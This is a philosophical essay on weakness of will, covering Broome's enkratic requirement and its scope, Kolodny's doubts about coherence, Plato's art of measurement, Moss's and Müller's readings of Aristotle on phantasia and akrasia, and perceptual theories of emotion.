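The enkratic requirement concerns intention, whereas Davidson's principle concerned action, because Broome thinks rationality depends only on a person's mind. He imagines a man who applies for house insurance, glances through the contract and pays the premium, but doesn't read a clause that excludes houses with cedar-shingle roofs like his. The man has failed to insure his house, but he is no less rational than he would have been with a tiled roof. Likewise, a traveller who sets out for the airport and finds the road closed has met the requirement, while the one who cancels has not,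 because she no longer intends to go.

The agent does not contradict herself, because she has a judgement but lacks the matching intention, and a missing intention has no content that could contradict the judgement. For the same reason, this version of the view needs no evidence that she has a hidden second judgement. If Austin judges that he ought to leave the extra segment of dessert, does not intend to leave it, and takes it, he is incoherent whatever else he thinks about the dessert.

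### Which attitude should yield

The sentence "rationality requires you to intend to go if you judge that you ought to" is ambiguous, and a good deal of recent work concerns the ambiguity. Let J stand for "you judge that you ought to go", I for "you intend to go", and R for "rationality requires that". The two readings are:

Wide scope: R(J → I)

Narrow scope: J → R(I)

The arrow means "if … then", and a statement of this form is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. On the wide-scope reading, R applies to the whole conditional, so the requirement rules out only the combination of judging that you ought to go and not intending to go. On the narrow-scope reading, R applies only to the intention, so once you judge that you ought to go, rationality requires you to intend to go.

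The traveller can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by forming the intention or by giving up the judgement, and the requirement does not favour either. Under the narrow-scope requirement she has to form the intention, at least while she still judges that she ought to go. Davidson's principle of continence, that people should perform the action they judge best, is closer to the narrow-scope reading.

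Broome has argued that switching from one reading to the other never changes who counts as fully rational, a thesis Fink examines in *The Property of Rationality*. This is because someone violates the wide-scope requirement if J is true and I is false, and she violates the narrow-scope requirement in the same circumstances, since it applies to her only if J is true. Both sides therefore agree that the traveller is incoherent when she cancels, but they disagree about what she has to do to correct the incoherence.

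The main argument for wide scope comes from bad judgements. Suppose a man persuades himself by wishful thinking that he ought to bet his savings on a horse. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires him to intend to place the bet. But if he realises his mistake and drops the judgement, he has surely not failed to do anything rationality required. On the wide-scope reading, dropping the judgement is a good way to become coherent. Inverse akrasia, in which a person acts rightly against a mistaken judgement, raises a similar problem for the narrow-scope reading.

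The best argument for narrow scope starts from how people change their minds. Kolodny (2007), in *State or process requirements?*, distinguishes requirements on a person's states at one time from requirements on the process by which she moves from one state to another, and argues that some process requirements are narrow in scope. The traveller's case makes this plausible. She can reason from "I ought to go" to an intention to go, but she cannot sensibly reason from "I don't intend to go" to "it isn't true that I ought to". That would be rationalising, and it seems wrong to count it as an equally good way to resolve the incoherence.

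A defender of wide scope can agree that this is bad reasoning but deny that the enkratic requirement makes it bad. Beliefs, including beliefs about what one ought to do, should be based on evidence. The traveller has learned nothing new about her father or about the safety of planes, so she has no grounds for changing her judgement. The man with the horse never had good grounds for his judgement. It seems right to me that coherence rules out the combination, and that the person's evidence determines which part of it she should give up.

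### Whether coherence matters in itself

If evidence and other reasons explain so much, coherence may add nothing. Broome introduces the problem by comparing rationality with fashion. Fashion prescribes that men do not wear bell-bottom trousers, but a man can still ask whether he has any reason to follow it. The traveller can likewise ask whether she has any reason to do what rationality requires. She could become coherent by persuading herself that her father will manage without her, even though he would be just as ill as before.

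Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there are no reasons to comply with the requirements of rationality in general. If some of those requirements are narrow in scope, and there is always a reason to comply with them, then the man who judges that he ought to bet his savings has a reason to intend to bet simply because he made that judgment. But judging that one ought to do something does not by itself create a reason to intend it. According to Kolodny's Transparency Account, the requirements still seem to bind us because we feel pressure from the reasons we believe we have. The traveller feels drawn to the airport because she thinks her father's illness is a reason to go, and she need not care about coherence.

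*Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that this explanation fails and proposes a genuine role for rational norms in its place. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* makes the more limited reply that anyone who takes reasons as basic, as Kolodny does, should accept that some of them are reasons to be rational. Andrew Reisner suggests that the enkratic principle, in its classic form, may not be a requirement of rationality, and considers whether rational requirements belong to a broader class of requirements on agents.

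Kolodny later went further and denied that "there are rational requirements of formal coherence as such". Broome calls this the myth theory. Its supporters accept that some people are more coherent than others, but think the fact uninteresting. A person who believes and intends what her reasons require will be coherent anyway, so incoherence is at most a sign that she has failed to respond to some reason. On this view, the traveller's real mistake was failing to respond to the good reason she had to go.

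But suppose her sister invented the illness to get her to visit. The traveller then had no such reason to go, though she sincerely judged that she ought to. It would be strange to call her cancellation rational. Broome makes the same point with a driver who ought to turn left but firmly believes, on misleading evidence, that he ought to turn right. Broome thinks only a philosopher would call it rational for the driver to turn left.

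A myth theorist can reply that reasons depend on a person's evidence, and the sister's phone call was evidence. Benjamin Kiesewetter, for example, holds that a fact is a reason for someone only if it is part of her evidence. Broome objects that this makes what people ought to do depend only on their minds, whereas on the common-sense view facts outside their minds can also make a difference. Even if the reply works for the traveller, the man with the horse is a harder case. Suppose he judges that he ought to bet and then akratically keeps his money. His evidence never supported betting, so his only failure to respond to reasons lies in his judgement. A myth theorist has to say that keeping the money adds nothing to his irrationality. I find that hard to accept, because he is doing what he thinks he ought not to do. But someone who already doubts that coherence matters may not be moved.

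Broome imagines an evil demon who threatens to destroy the world unless you hold some contradictory beliefs. He uses the example against the idea that people have special reasons to keep their attitudes coherent. Your reasons, taken together, may require you to hold the contradictory beliefs, but you will not be fully rational if you do. If so, responding correctly to reasons does not guarantee coherence, contrary to the myth theory. But many people will feel that the threat is a reason to *get* yourself to hold the beliefs and not a reason for the beliefs themselves, which makes the example less decisive.

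In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) reports Alex Worsnip's argument that responding to one's evidence can conflict with keeping one's beliefs coherent with one's judgements about them. Agolli adds that Worsnip has since defended the priority of coherence in a central class of such conflicts. These conflicts can arise in ordinary situations. Suppose a nurse at the end of a double shift works out a dose correctly, then learns that nurses as tired as she is usually get such sums wrong. Her arithmetic supports the belief that the dose is right, but what she has learned about tired nurses supports the judgement that she isn't justified in believing it. If she follows both pieces of evidence, she ends up incoherent.

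This is hard to reconcile with the myth theory, on which coherence is a by-product of responding to reasons. Its supporters could adopt a view that Agolli attributes to Titelbaum, that nobody can rationally be mistaken about what rationality requires of her. The nurse would then be wrong to accept that her belief is unjustified, however good the statistics about tired nurses are. That seems very demanding, since she cannot tell whether she is one of the nurses who got the sum right.

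## Plato and Aristotle on being misled by how things appear

The tired nurse has reason to distrust her sum, and Plato thought everyone has similar reason to distrust how pleasures look, because a pleasure, like a visible object, seems larger when it is close. In the *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues from this that people who seem to act against their knowledge have made a mistake of measurement. Aristotle kept the comparison with eyesight, but he also thought that such people struggle with themselves, and a mistake of measurement involves no struggle.

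### Being overcome by pleasure

Socrates starts from the common belief that a man can know what is best and still obey passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear, which drag his knowledge about like a slave. If he drinks too much while knowing that he shouldn't, most people say that pleasure overcame him. Socrates wants to show that this explanation makes no sense.

He first asks what is bad about such pleasures. He suggests that people object to the disease and poverty that come later, not to the enjoyment itself, and that they do so because disease and poverty are painful. Likewise, people call physical training and cautery good, though unpleasant, because they lead to health, which brings pleasure or relief from pain. If nobody can name any other standard, "good" and "pleasant" are two names for one thing, and so are "bad" and "painful".

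Socrates can then replace "pleasure" with "good" in the popular explanation that a man does what is bad, knowing that it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him. The man now does what he knows is bad because the *good* overcomes him, and Socrates imagines a rude questioner laughing at this. The good cannot have been worth the bad that came with it, or the man would have made no mistake. But goods and evils can differ in worth only by size or number, so "overcome by pleasure" must mean that he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Socrates concludes that the man misjudged their sizes, and that what people call being overcome is really ignorance.

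The argument assumes that pleasure is the only good, and scholars disagree about whether Plato believed this. Wilburn (2016) argues for an *ad hominem* reading, which attributes the claim to ordinary people and to Protagoras, the sophist Socrates is questioning.

The argument also has a gap that hedonism does not fill. When we say that something overcame a man, we ordinarily mean how strongly it moved him, but Socrates asks how much it was worth. A pleasure might move the man more strongly than he thinks it deserves, as Mele says of rewards that seem close. Socrates closes the gap by adding that nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is bad when he could have something better. Plato has him present this as a fact about human nature, and everyone in the room agrees. But Socrates gives little reason to accept it to a reader who thinks that people often choose what they believe is worse.

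### The art of measurement

Socrates argues that a pleasure today and a pleasure next year can differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain. A practised weigher would put both on the scales, along with their nearness or distance, and choose the heavier. But most people lack this skill. The same object looks larger, and the same sound seems louder, when it is near. If our welfare depended on choosing large objects over small ones, Socrates says, "the power of appearance" would lead us astray and make us keep changing our minds. An "art of measurement" would save us by showing us the true sizes. He thinks choosing between pleasures requires the same art.

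A small example shows how the mistake would work. A woman has enough money for either a dinner tonight or a concert in thirty days' time. The dinner would give her 10 units of pleasure and the concert 24. Plato offers no formula for how pleasures shrink with distance, but suppose that

apparent size = real size ÷ (1 + days away ÷ 10)

A pleasure ten days away then looks half its real size, and one thirty days away looks a quarter of it. The two treats look to her like this:

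| | Dinner (really 10) | Concert (really 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the dinner | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 20 days before the dinner | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| On the evening of the dinner | 10.0 | 6.0 |

For weeks she plans to save her money for the concert. About eleven days before the dinner, the dinner starts to look like the larger pleasure, and on the evening itself it looks much larger, so she spends the money. On the night of the concert, the concert looks its full size again, and she wishes she had waited. Psychologists have since studied reversals of this kind in experiments with delayed rewards.

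In this story she never acts against what she thinks at the time. Two months earlier she judged the concert better, but by the time she sits down to dinner she has changed her mind, so she is not akratic.

Socrates thinks this is all that ever happens. He says that nobody who has "knowledge or thought" of a better action open to him will do the worse one, so his denial covers belief as well as knowledge. The advantage of knowledge over true belief seems to be that it lasts. The woman's first opinion about the concert was correct, but she had no way to hold on to it as the dinner came closer. If she had measured the two pleasures, she would have known on each of those days that 24 is more than 10.

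Socrates treats fear in the same way, describing it as an expectation of evil. He argues that cowards refuse to go to war because they do not know what is dreadful and what isn't. On this view, the traveller who cancels her flight has misjudged the danger or the value of seeing her father. But she has already measured both, and she would still give the same answer as she cancels. Socrates would have to reply that she no longer believes the accident figures, whatever she says.

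The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after measuring shows that they are equal, so the comparison with eyesight suggests that an appearance can persist after the judgement has been corrected. In the *Protagoras*, an appearance affects what people do by changing what they judge. That account does not fit someone whose judgement conflicts with how things appear to them at the same moment, but Aristotle offers one that does.

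### Phantasia and the apparent good

Moss (2009), in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, finds the description in *De Anima*, Aristotle's treatise on the soul. Its key term is *phantasia*, the capacity to experience appearances that resemble perceptions. Translators usually write "imagination", but Moss leaves the word untranslated because its Greek root means "to appear". Animals have phantasia although they cannot reason, and many of the appearances it produces are false.

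In Book III, chapter 10, Aristotle argues that animals and people move because they desire something and in some way find it good. When a person finds a thing good by reasoning about it, her desire for it is rational, and Aristotle calls it a wish. When the thing simply appears good to her phantasia, her desire for it is an appetite. An akratic person's wish and appetite conflict. She reasons that she should hold back because of the future, but the pleasure in front of her appears good "without qualification", which Aristotle attributes to "a failure to look to the future".

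Moss argues that phantasia can present a pleasure as good without qualification just by leaving things out, which takes no sophisticated thinking. A third slice of cake is good in one way, because it is pleasant now, and bad in others, such as the stomach ache that follows. An appearance that includes the pleasure but omits the stomach ache presents the cake as simply good, even though nobody has compared the two.

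Aristotle's favourite illusion works in the same way. The sun appears to be a foot across, even to someone who believes that it is larger than the inhabited earth. Aristotle uses this to prove that phantasia and belief are different, since here one is false and the other true. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he says much the same about pleasure, which appears good even to some people who do not believe that it is, because phantasia and belief belong to different parts of the soul. Moss reads the two passages together and concludes that a person who wants the cake while judging that she should leave it is in the same state as a person who looks at the sun and knows that it is larger than it appears.

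This lets Aristotle describe her conflict without giving her contradictory judgements. The cake looks good to her, but her only judgement about it is that she ought to avoid it. It also lets him distinguish people who might behave alike. The third slice does not even look good to a temperate person. It looks good to a self-controlled person, but she refuses it. It also looks good to an akratic person, who eats it. A self-indulgent person eats it too, but he feels no conflict because he believes that pursuing such pleasures is good.

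Moss finds some support for the parallel in Aristotle's odd remarks about melancholics. Aristotle says in his psychological works that they have unusually lively appearances, and in his ethics that they are especially prone to akrasia.

### Having an illusion and being taken in by it

The self-controlled person and the akratic person experience the same false appearance, so the appearance alone cannot explain why only the akratic person eats. Aristotle discusses what might explain the difference in *De Insomniis*, a short work on dreams.

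Aristotle writes that cracks in a wall may look like animals to people with a fever. If the fever is slight, they notice that the appearance is false, but if it is severe, they don't, and they may even move about in response to what they seem to see. Strong emotions have similar effects. A frightened coward mistakes a stranger for his enemy because of a slight likeness, and a man in love mistakes a stranger for his beloved.

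Dreamers vary in the same way. Sometimes a sleeper realises that he is dreaming, and something in him says that the figure he sees appears to be Coriscus, a man he knows, but isn't. If he does not realise that he is dreaming, nothing in him contradicts the dream.

A person can therefore experience a false appearance without believing it. She is misled only if she also fails to reject it, which can happen even when her mind is working well. Aristotle mentions someone who sees one object as two because a finger is pressed under his eye. If he doesn't notice the finger, he will believe there are two objects, and his only fault is that he lacks a piece of information. The feverish person is worse off because her illness has damaged the ability she needs to correct her mistake.

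Moss adds that a person can be taken in by an appearance without believing it. The feverish person may have stopped resisting the appearance of animals on the wall, so that it guides her by default, without ever deciding that they are there. Moss is unsure whether Aristotle had a settled view about fever, but she thinks he clearly held this view about akrasia, because he denies that the akratic person ever comes to believe that she ought to pursue the pleasure.

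Moss thinks Aristotle had a good reason to deny that an akratic person sees perfectly well that the cake is bad for her and eats it anyway. Nobody would believe a woman who swatted at the cracks in her wall and explained, "I know those are only cracks, but they look like animals." If she really knew they were cracks, she would leave them alone. By the same reasoning, someone who acts on the cake's appearance of being good cannot fully recognise, as she eats, that the appearance is false.

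### How the struggle ends in ignorance

The parallel helps Moss with an old difficulty in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In Book I Aristotle says that akratic people's impulses lead in opposite directions, and he compares them to someone with paralysed limbs who tries to move them to the right and finds them going left. In Book VII, chapter 3, he asks whether such people act knowingly, and he compares them to those who are asleep, mad or drunk, who in one way have their knowledge and in another way do not. He ends by conceding that Socrates was partly right. But if an akratic person doesn't know that she is doing wrong, it is hard to see what she could be struggling against. W. D. Ross complained that the chapter left out the moral struggle, and Cook Wilson suggested in 1879 that Aristotle had not written it.

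Moss's solution is that the struggle comes first and the ignorance ends it. Suppose a woman judges that she ought not to eat a third slice of cake, and so has a rational desire to leave it. The cake also appears good to her, so she has an appetite for it. For a while the two desires conflict. But an appetite is partly a condition of the body, and Aristotle thinks it can affect the mind as fever or wine does. As her appetite grows, she loses the ability to reject the appearance that the cake is good. She can then no longer use her judgement, and the rational desire that depended on it lapses. Nothing now opposes her appetite, so she eats. Later she recovers her knowledge, much as a drunk person sobers up. Aristotle leaves it to students of nature to explain how this happens.

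On this account, appetite wins the struggle because the rational desire stops resisting, as if it had fallen asleep, not because appetite is stronger. This is why Moss thinks Aristotle needed to describe both a struggle and ignorance. Without the struggle, his akratic person would be no different from someone who eats the cake absent-mindedly, and without the ignorance he would have to allow that people act on appearances they recognise as false.

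The appetite is supposed to come from the cake's looking good, yet Aristotle also says that appetites and emotions change how things look, as fear does for the coward. This may seem circular. Moss responds by distinguishing a general craving from a desire for a particular object. The craving for something sweet makes this cake look good, and because it looks good, the craving becomes a desire for this cake.

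Aristotle also anticipates the objection that akratic people often say they are doing wrong. He replies that a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles, and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they do not yet understand. Akratic people, he thinks, speak in the same way, like actors. He would presumably say the same of the traveller who murmurs "I ought to go" as she cancels.

### Rival readings of *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.3

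Readers disagree about this chapter more than about most of Aristotle's writing, mainly because several of his remarks in it are hard to reconcile. He writes that a person who puts together a general and a particular premise must at once draw the conclusion, or act on it if the premises concern action. He then describes someone who is faced with something sweet and holds a general belief that forbids her to taste it. She also believes that sweet things are pleasant and that this is sweet, and Aristotle says that the last of these beliefs is active. She thinks she should avoid the thing, but her appetite leads her to it. A few lines later he says that she either lacks "the last *protasis*", a belief about something perceptible, or has it only in the way that a drunk person has the verses he recites. *Protasis* can mean either a premise or a proposition.

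On the traditional reading, she lacks the particular premise. She knows that she should avoid sweets but does not register that this is one. But Aristotle has just called the belief "this is sweet" active, and she seems to have concluded that she should avoid the thing. Some interpreters reply that there are two particular premises, and that she notices that the food is pleasant but overlooks that it is unhealthy. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control*, finds this mysterious in cases where a single feature makes the food both pleasant and unhealthy. A man may want the chips because they are deep-fried and have resolved not to eat them for the same reason. The reading also makes it hard to see how he acts voluntarily, as Aristotle insists that akratic people do.

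Martin Pickavé and Jennifer Whiting suggest that she loses her grip on the general belief instead. The last lines of the chapter can be read this way, but the reading fits badly with the remark that the belief she lacks is about something perceptible. Müller adds that someone whose appetite has made her forget her decision seems merely forgetful.

Other interpreters, including David Charles on Müller's account, hold that she has all the premises and draws the right conclusion, but that her knowledge is too weak to move her. This reading fits the case of the woman faced with something sweet well, but it is harder to reconcile with Aristotle's claim that anyone who combines the premises must act. It also makes her weakness a lasting trait, whereas the comparison with drunkenness implies that she recovers from it.

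Moss is inclined to think that the woman loses only the conclusion, "avoid this", because only that directly contradicts the appearance that the cake is worth having. But Moss does not consider the matter settled, and admits that the chapter never mentions false appearances and hardly mentions phantasia. Aristotle's remark that the akratic person acts, in a way, under the influence of reason and belief is a bigger problem for her account. If the woman's appetite depends on the belief that the cake is pleasant, it should fail when her reason does. Moss replies that if a father mentions that there is cake in the cupboard and then falls asleep, his child can still go and find it. Similarly, a belief might first draw the woman's attention to the cake, and phantasia could keep it looking good after her reason has stopped working. That seems a fair reply, especially since Aristotle says later in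 Book VII that perception alone can start an appetite.

Müller agrees with Moss that appetite disables reason, but he thinks that the difficult remarks concern different times. The passage about the sweet thing describes the woman before she gives in, and the comparison with drunkenness describes her while she acts. In the second state she cannot grasp the reasons for her decision *as* reasons, and without them a decision to forgo a pleasure cannot move her. She keeps what Aristotle calls experience, a practical skill built from memories. Similarly, a person can know that ibuprofen relieves headaches, and look for a substitute when there is none in the house, without knowing why it works. Aristotle says in Book VI that akratic people can deliberate about how to get what they want, which seems to count against Müller's reading. Müller replies that they do this before they lose control.

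He also objects that Moss does not need an illusion. If appetite has disabled the woman's reason, that already explains why she follows the pleasant prospect in front of her, without any distortion in how it looks. This is a good objection to the idea that appetite, like a fever, makes the cake look better than it otherwise would. It has less force if the cake's appearance is like that of the sun, which looks a foot across even to healthy eyes. Moss's main account requires only that the cake look good in a way that leaves out its drawbacks.

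### Whether clear-eyed akrasia survives

On Moss's interpretation it doesn't. A person can no more eat the cake while fully recognising that she ought not to than the woman can swat at what she knows to be cracks. Moss accepts that this leaves out Austin's second helping of dessert and Davidson's man who gets up to brush his teeth, because neither case involves a strong passion. She says that people may sometimes act irrationally with a clear head, but that Aristotle was not trying to explain those cases when he wrote about akrasia.

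Müller thinks a mild desire may be enough to disable the reason of someone who has never trained herself to resist it, just as a mild storm can sink a boat with a careless crew. This extends the account to calmer people. But when a man shows no sign of agitation or confusion, his taking the ice cream may be the only evidence that his reason has failed.

When people say that someone knew better, they do not usually mean that she acted against a judgement she could not use at that moment. An akratic person might still seem to satisfy the modern definition, because she has not lost her judgement for good, just as a sleeping geometer still knows geometry.

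The traveller's case would count against Müller if she could still *use* her reasons. Her careful reading of the refund terms does not count against him, since people can cancel a booking by relying on experience. Nor does her saying that she ought to go, since a drunk can recite verses. But suppose that her sister rings while the website is open and asks whether the visit could wait a week. The traveller explains that it couldn't, because the doctors expect their father to be much worse by then, and then she hangs up and cancels. She is not just repeating lines like an actor, because she has answered a question that was not in the script.

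Müller allows for interruptions of this sort. He describes a smoker who gives in late at night and finds that he has run out of cigarettes. Having to work out where to buy more sets him thinking again, and he renews his resolution not to smoke. The smoker could also have given in a second time. Müller could therefore say that the traveller's reason came back while she was on the phone and failed again before she clicked the button, but the click is the only thing in her behaviour that suggests this.

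One could also keep Aristotle's appearances and give up the claim that nobody acts on an appearance she knows to be false. The woman swatting at her wall is baffling partly because cracks that look like animals do not by themselves give her a motive. She would also need to be afraid of animals or want some peace. But when something appears good or dangerous, the appearance itself brings a desire with it, on Aristotle's own view. Moss notes the objection, mentioning David Hume's example of a man hanging over a precipice in an iron cage, and concedes that such appearances might overpower knowledge by brute strength. She says Aristotle may have overlooked this possibility or had reasons to reject it. Modern theories that treat emotions as perceptions of value can allow it. If it is a real possibility, the traveller may know throughout that the plane is safe and that she ought to be on it. The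 way the flight appears to her would then explain why she wants to stay at home, but not why she gave in when a braver passenger with the same fear did not.

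## The view that emotions and desires are perceptions of value

On Moss's reading of Aristotle, a third slice of cake can look good to someone who judges that she should not eat it. Several philosophers now think that an emotion is itself a way for something to look good or bad. On this view, fearing a flight is having it appear dangerous to you, and feeling disgust at a carcass is having it appear disgusting. Milona (2021) calls the view perceptualism and defines it as the claim that emotional experiences essentially involve "non-doxastic, affective representations of value". "Non-doxastic" means that the representations are not beliefs, and "affective" means that they are felt. If the view is right, a flight can appear dangerous to a traveller who believes it is safe, without her contradicting herself.

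### The argument by analogy

Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues for the view by comparing emotions with sense experiences, such as seeing a field of blue poppies. Both have a felt quality, since there is something it is like to see blue or to be afraid. Both start automatically, so nobody can simply decide to see snow as orange or to feel fear, although a frightened person can calm herself a little by breathing slowly. Both also respond to the world, as when a poppy causes the experience of blue or a huge dog running towards someone causes fear.

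Emotions and sense experiences can also be correct or incorrect. People criticise a man for fearing a harmless spider, which suggests that his fear represents the spider as something to be feared. In philosophers' terms, his fear has correctness conditions.

Tappolet also argues that emotions, like sense experiences, have non-conceptual content. She defines concepts as the parts of a thought that allow it to figure in reasoning. Someone who judges that a cat is black and that a crow is black can infer that at least two animals are black, because the concept *black* occurs in all three judgements. But a person can see a jagged mountain range without the concept *jagged*, and a baby can be afraid without any concept of danger. Some fears do need concepts, since nobody can fear a financial meltdown without knowing what one is. Tappolet claims only that representing the meltdown *as fearsome*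 doesn't require the concept *fearsome*. Emotions also vary by degree, as colour experiences do. Intense fear, for example, might suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. In *Emotions Inside Out*, Tappolet argues that the main arguments for non-conceptual content in sense experience all apply to emotions too.

The last similarity is that emotions, like perceptions, can persist despite contrary beliefs. Someone watching an angry tiger may stay terrified after she notices the iron bars, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

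Some of these similarities matter more to the argument than others. Tappolet herself leaves non-conceptual content off her list of the features that matter most for counting something as a perception. Beliefs share three of the other five, because they too arise without a decision, respond to the world and can be incorrect. Headaches also start automatically and have a felt quality. Fear differs from a headache in that it can be mistaken, and from a belief, apart from how it feels, in that it can persist against what the person believes. The argument therefore depends mainly on correctness conditions and insulation.

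Critics have questioned whether emotions and desires are perceptions of value. Deonna and Teroni hold that emotions are evaluative attitudes without evaluative content. On their view, fear of a flight is correct only if the flight is dangerous, but the fear does not represent the flight as dangerous. Similarly, a belief is correct only if it is true, but someone who believes that it is raining need not be thinking about truth. Milona defends perceptualism against this challenge. The dispute matters less for akrasia than for the theory of emotion, because on both accounts fear can be mistaken and is not a judgement.

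The doubt about insulation is more serious. Pendoley argued that beliefs can be hard to change too. If so, the persistence of a fear does not show that it isn't a belief, and the perceptual theorist needs another way to tell emotions from beliefs.

### Conflict without contradiction

Döring (2007), in *Seeing What to Do*, distinguishes belief from perception by the attitude a person takes. Someone who believes a thing regards it as true, whereas in perception it only appears true. A woman who says she knows the Müller-Lyer lines are equal but believes one is longer contradicts herself. If she says she knows they are equal but *sees* one as longer, she is only describing an illusion. Döring calls such cases "conflict without contradiction".

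Döring applies it to Fiona, who has studied frogs carefully and knows that they are harmless, but cannot help seeing them as dangerous. To answer critics who might dismiss Fiona as phobic, Döring cites Hume's example of a man in an iron cage, who trembles at the drop below although he knows that the cage will hold him. Most people would tremble there, even though nothing is wrong with their beliefs.

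This test does not depend on how long a state lasts. However stubborn a belief is, it still sounds absurd to admit to it while claiming to know the opposite. The test also explains why a woman who fears a plane she calls safe is less baffling than one who calls the plane both safe and a death trap. A defender of the judgement theory could reply that people say "I believe" only of beliefs they stand by, and that the frightened woman has a second belief she would never report that way. That is possible, but the defender would then need to explain why the unreported state counts as a belief.

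Döring also has to explain why a fear and a belief conflict at all, since a film about a plane crash does not conflict with the belief that one's own flight is safe. She answers that people normally rely on their emotions, as they rely on their eyes, to learn about the world, so when a fear and a belief diverge, two trusted sources conflict. Laasik, in *Recalcitrant Emotions*, describes this as a conflict between strands of evidence. He adds that experiences can conflict with one another as well as with judgements; for example, a stick in water may look bent but feel straight.

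Neither source can correct the other by argument. Döring imagines someone who finds a man's irritating behaviour funny because it is so over the top. She can point out to a friend everything that makes it funny, and he may even conclude that it probably is funny, but he cannot reason his way into being amused. Similarly, the traveller can infer from the accident figures that the flight is safe, but they don't make it look safe to her.

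Grzankowski's complaint that fear is less innocent than an illusion applies here too, and *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* calls the analogy misleading.

### Organs, prior beliefs and reasons

Emotions also differ from the senses in ways that might count against calling them perceptions. For example, people see with their eyes and hear with their ears but have no organ for detecting danger. Tappolet replies that perception doesn't always need an organ. People perceive the position of their own limbs through receptors in the joints, which hardly count as sense organs, and they perceive speech by combining sight and hearing. These examples support her reply, but joint receptors are still physical detectors that register the position of a limb. Nothing comparable registers the danger of a flight, so the information in fear must come from another source.

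An emotion depends on what philosophers call a cognitive basis. Before someone can fear a dog, she has to see, hear, remember or imagine one, or believe that one is there. If a traveller fears her flight while she is still at home, with no plane in sight, her fear rests on her belief that she is due to fly. Tappolet concedes that emotions give less direct access to the world than the senses do. She still counts them as perceptions, because she favours a broad definition on which perception is just awareness of things and their qualities. She does not mind if others prefer to call emotions "quasi-perceptions". The choice of term does not matter for an account of akrasia, where the important point is that the flight can appear dangerous to someone who does not judge it to be.

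Cognitive bases also help with a problem that judgement theorists raised for their rivals, which is that emotions usually change with new information but the appearance of the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't. Tappolet's example is fear for a friend who may have been hurt in an accident. The fear ends when the friend turns out to be unharmed, because the news removes the belief on which the fear rested. If the traveller learned that her flight was cancelled, her fear would lose its basis in the same way. The accident figures leave that basis in place, since she is still due to fly, and bear only on how dangerous flying is. A perceptual theorist can therefore expect news that removes an emotion's basis to change the emotion far more readily than news that leaves the basis in place. The division is not perfectly sharp, because some nervous flyers do find statistics calming, but Tappolet claims only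 that beliefs outside the basis have limited influence.

Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire go further, arguing that the evaluative part of an emotion comes from habits, associations, past experience and general beliefs, not from the emotion itself. An emotion would then be like a red flag, in Tappolet's comparison, attached to information the person already had. The traveller might have learned to associate planes with danger during a rough landing, and her fear would merely draw her attention to what she had already learned.

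Dokic and Lemaire argue that if fear resembles colour vision, it can at most present a flight as apt to frighten people. But a dangerous flight *merits* fear, and plenty of things frighten people without meriting it. Tappolet accepts this distinction but replies that perception can present more than powers to cause experiences, since people also see shapes, and a shape is not merely such a power. This answers part of the argument, but a shape does not merit any response either, so the example does not show that a person can perceive what merits fear. Even if Dokic and Lemaire are right, though, the traveller can reject the information the flag is attached to and find that the flag is still there.

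People also ask one another for reasons for their emotions. Someone who is afraid of a dog might cite its sharp teeth and short temper, but it would be odd to ask someone for her reasons for seeing poppies as blue. Michael Brady uses this difference to argue against the perceptual theory. In normal conditions, "I can see that they are" settles whether the poppies are blue, but "I admire her" doesn't answer the question of why you find Sarah admirable.

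Tappolet traces the difference mainly to the nature of values. A dog is dangerous *because of* its teeth and its temper, so mentioning them points to what makes the fear correct, much as one might point out of the window to convince somebody that it is raining. She accepts that the rest of the difference lies in the emotions themselves, which are only as well justified as the states they rest on. If a trustworthy friend has said that a fierce-looking dog is a toothless puppy, fear based on the belief that it has sharp teeth is unjustified. But an unjustified fear can still be correct, as an unjustified belief can be true. Tappolet also claims only that emotions give judgements *prima facie* support, which other evidence can defeat.

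Her reply means that emotions could still be a source of information about value, but it makes them less like the Müller-Lyer illusion. If the traveller's friends ask why she is afraid and she says she has no reason, she is admitting to a fault, whereas it is not a fault to see the lines as unequal without a reason.

### From fear to action

The traveller's fear does not yet explain how she can cancel while judging that she ought to go. Davidson held that people who act intentionally judge their action better than the alternatives, which made akrasia look impossible. In her encyclopedia entry on weakness of will, Tappolet considers a weaker claim, that people who act intentionally see something good in what they do. She suggests that they might see this good through an emotion, without making any evaluative judgement. David Velleman proposes, more radically, that people can intentionally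 aim at what is bad, but Tappolet thinks it is then hard to make sense of what they are doing.

Tappolet had developed the suggestion earlier, in *Emotions and the intelligibility of akratic action* (2003). If emotions are perceptions of value, an emotion can make an action intelligible even when the person's better judgement opposes it. The traveller's fear presents the flight as dangerous, and avoiding danger is understandable. This account does not have to assume a hidden verdict that staying is better on the whole, for which the judgement theory had so little evidence. Tappolet adds that an akratic action may even be more rational than following the judgement, because the judgement, rather than the emotion, may be mistaken.

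Tappolet's explanation also differs from Davidson's. On his account, the traveller acts on the thought that staying would spare her the terror, so her fear is treated as an unpleasant experience to avoid. Tappolet thinks she is responding to the danger that the flight appears to pose. Suppose a doctor offered the traveller a pill that would keep her calm throughout the flight. If she only wanted to avoid terror, the pill would remove her reason for cancelling. But if the flight looks dangerous to her now, she might well refuse the pill and cancel anyway.

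Döring agrees that emotions people do not endorse can still affect what they do. In her example, someone sees an adult harshly punish a toddler for dropping his ice cream and judges that she ought to protest, but fear and embarrassment hold her back. Döring denies, however, that an emotion can make an action rational, or even intelligible to the person who performs it, unless that person takes the emotion at face value and judges accordingly. The traveller does not do that, so her fear would explain why she cancels but would not make cancelling intelligible to her. Mark Johnston, whose view Döring discusses, thinks that feelings can make an action reasonable without any such judgement.

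Döring's position fits the bewilderment that Davidson noticed in akratic people. But the traveller is far less bewildering than a man Warren Quinn imagined, who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want music or news, has nothing against silence, and sees no good in turning the radios on. Anyone who has been frightened can understand the traveller, whether or not they think she acted reasonably. Tappolet's claim that emotions make akratic actions intelligible requires only this kind of understanding.

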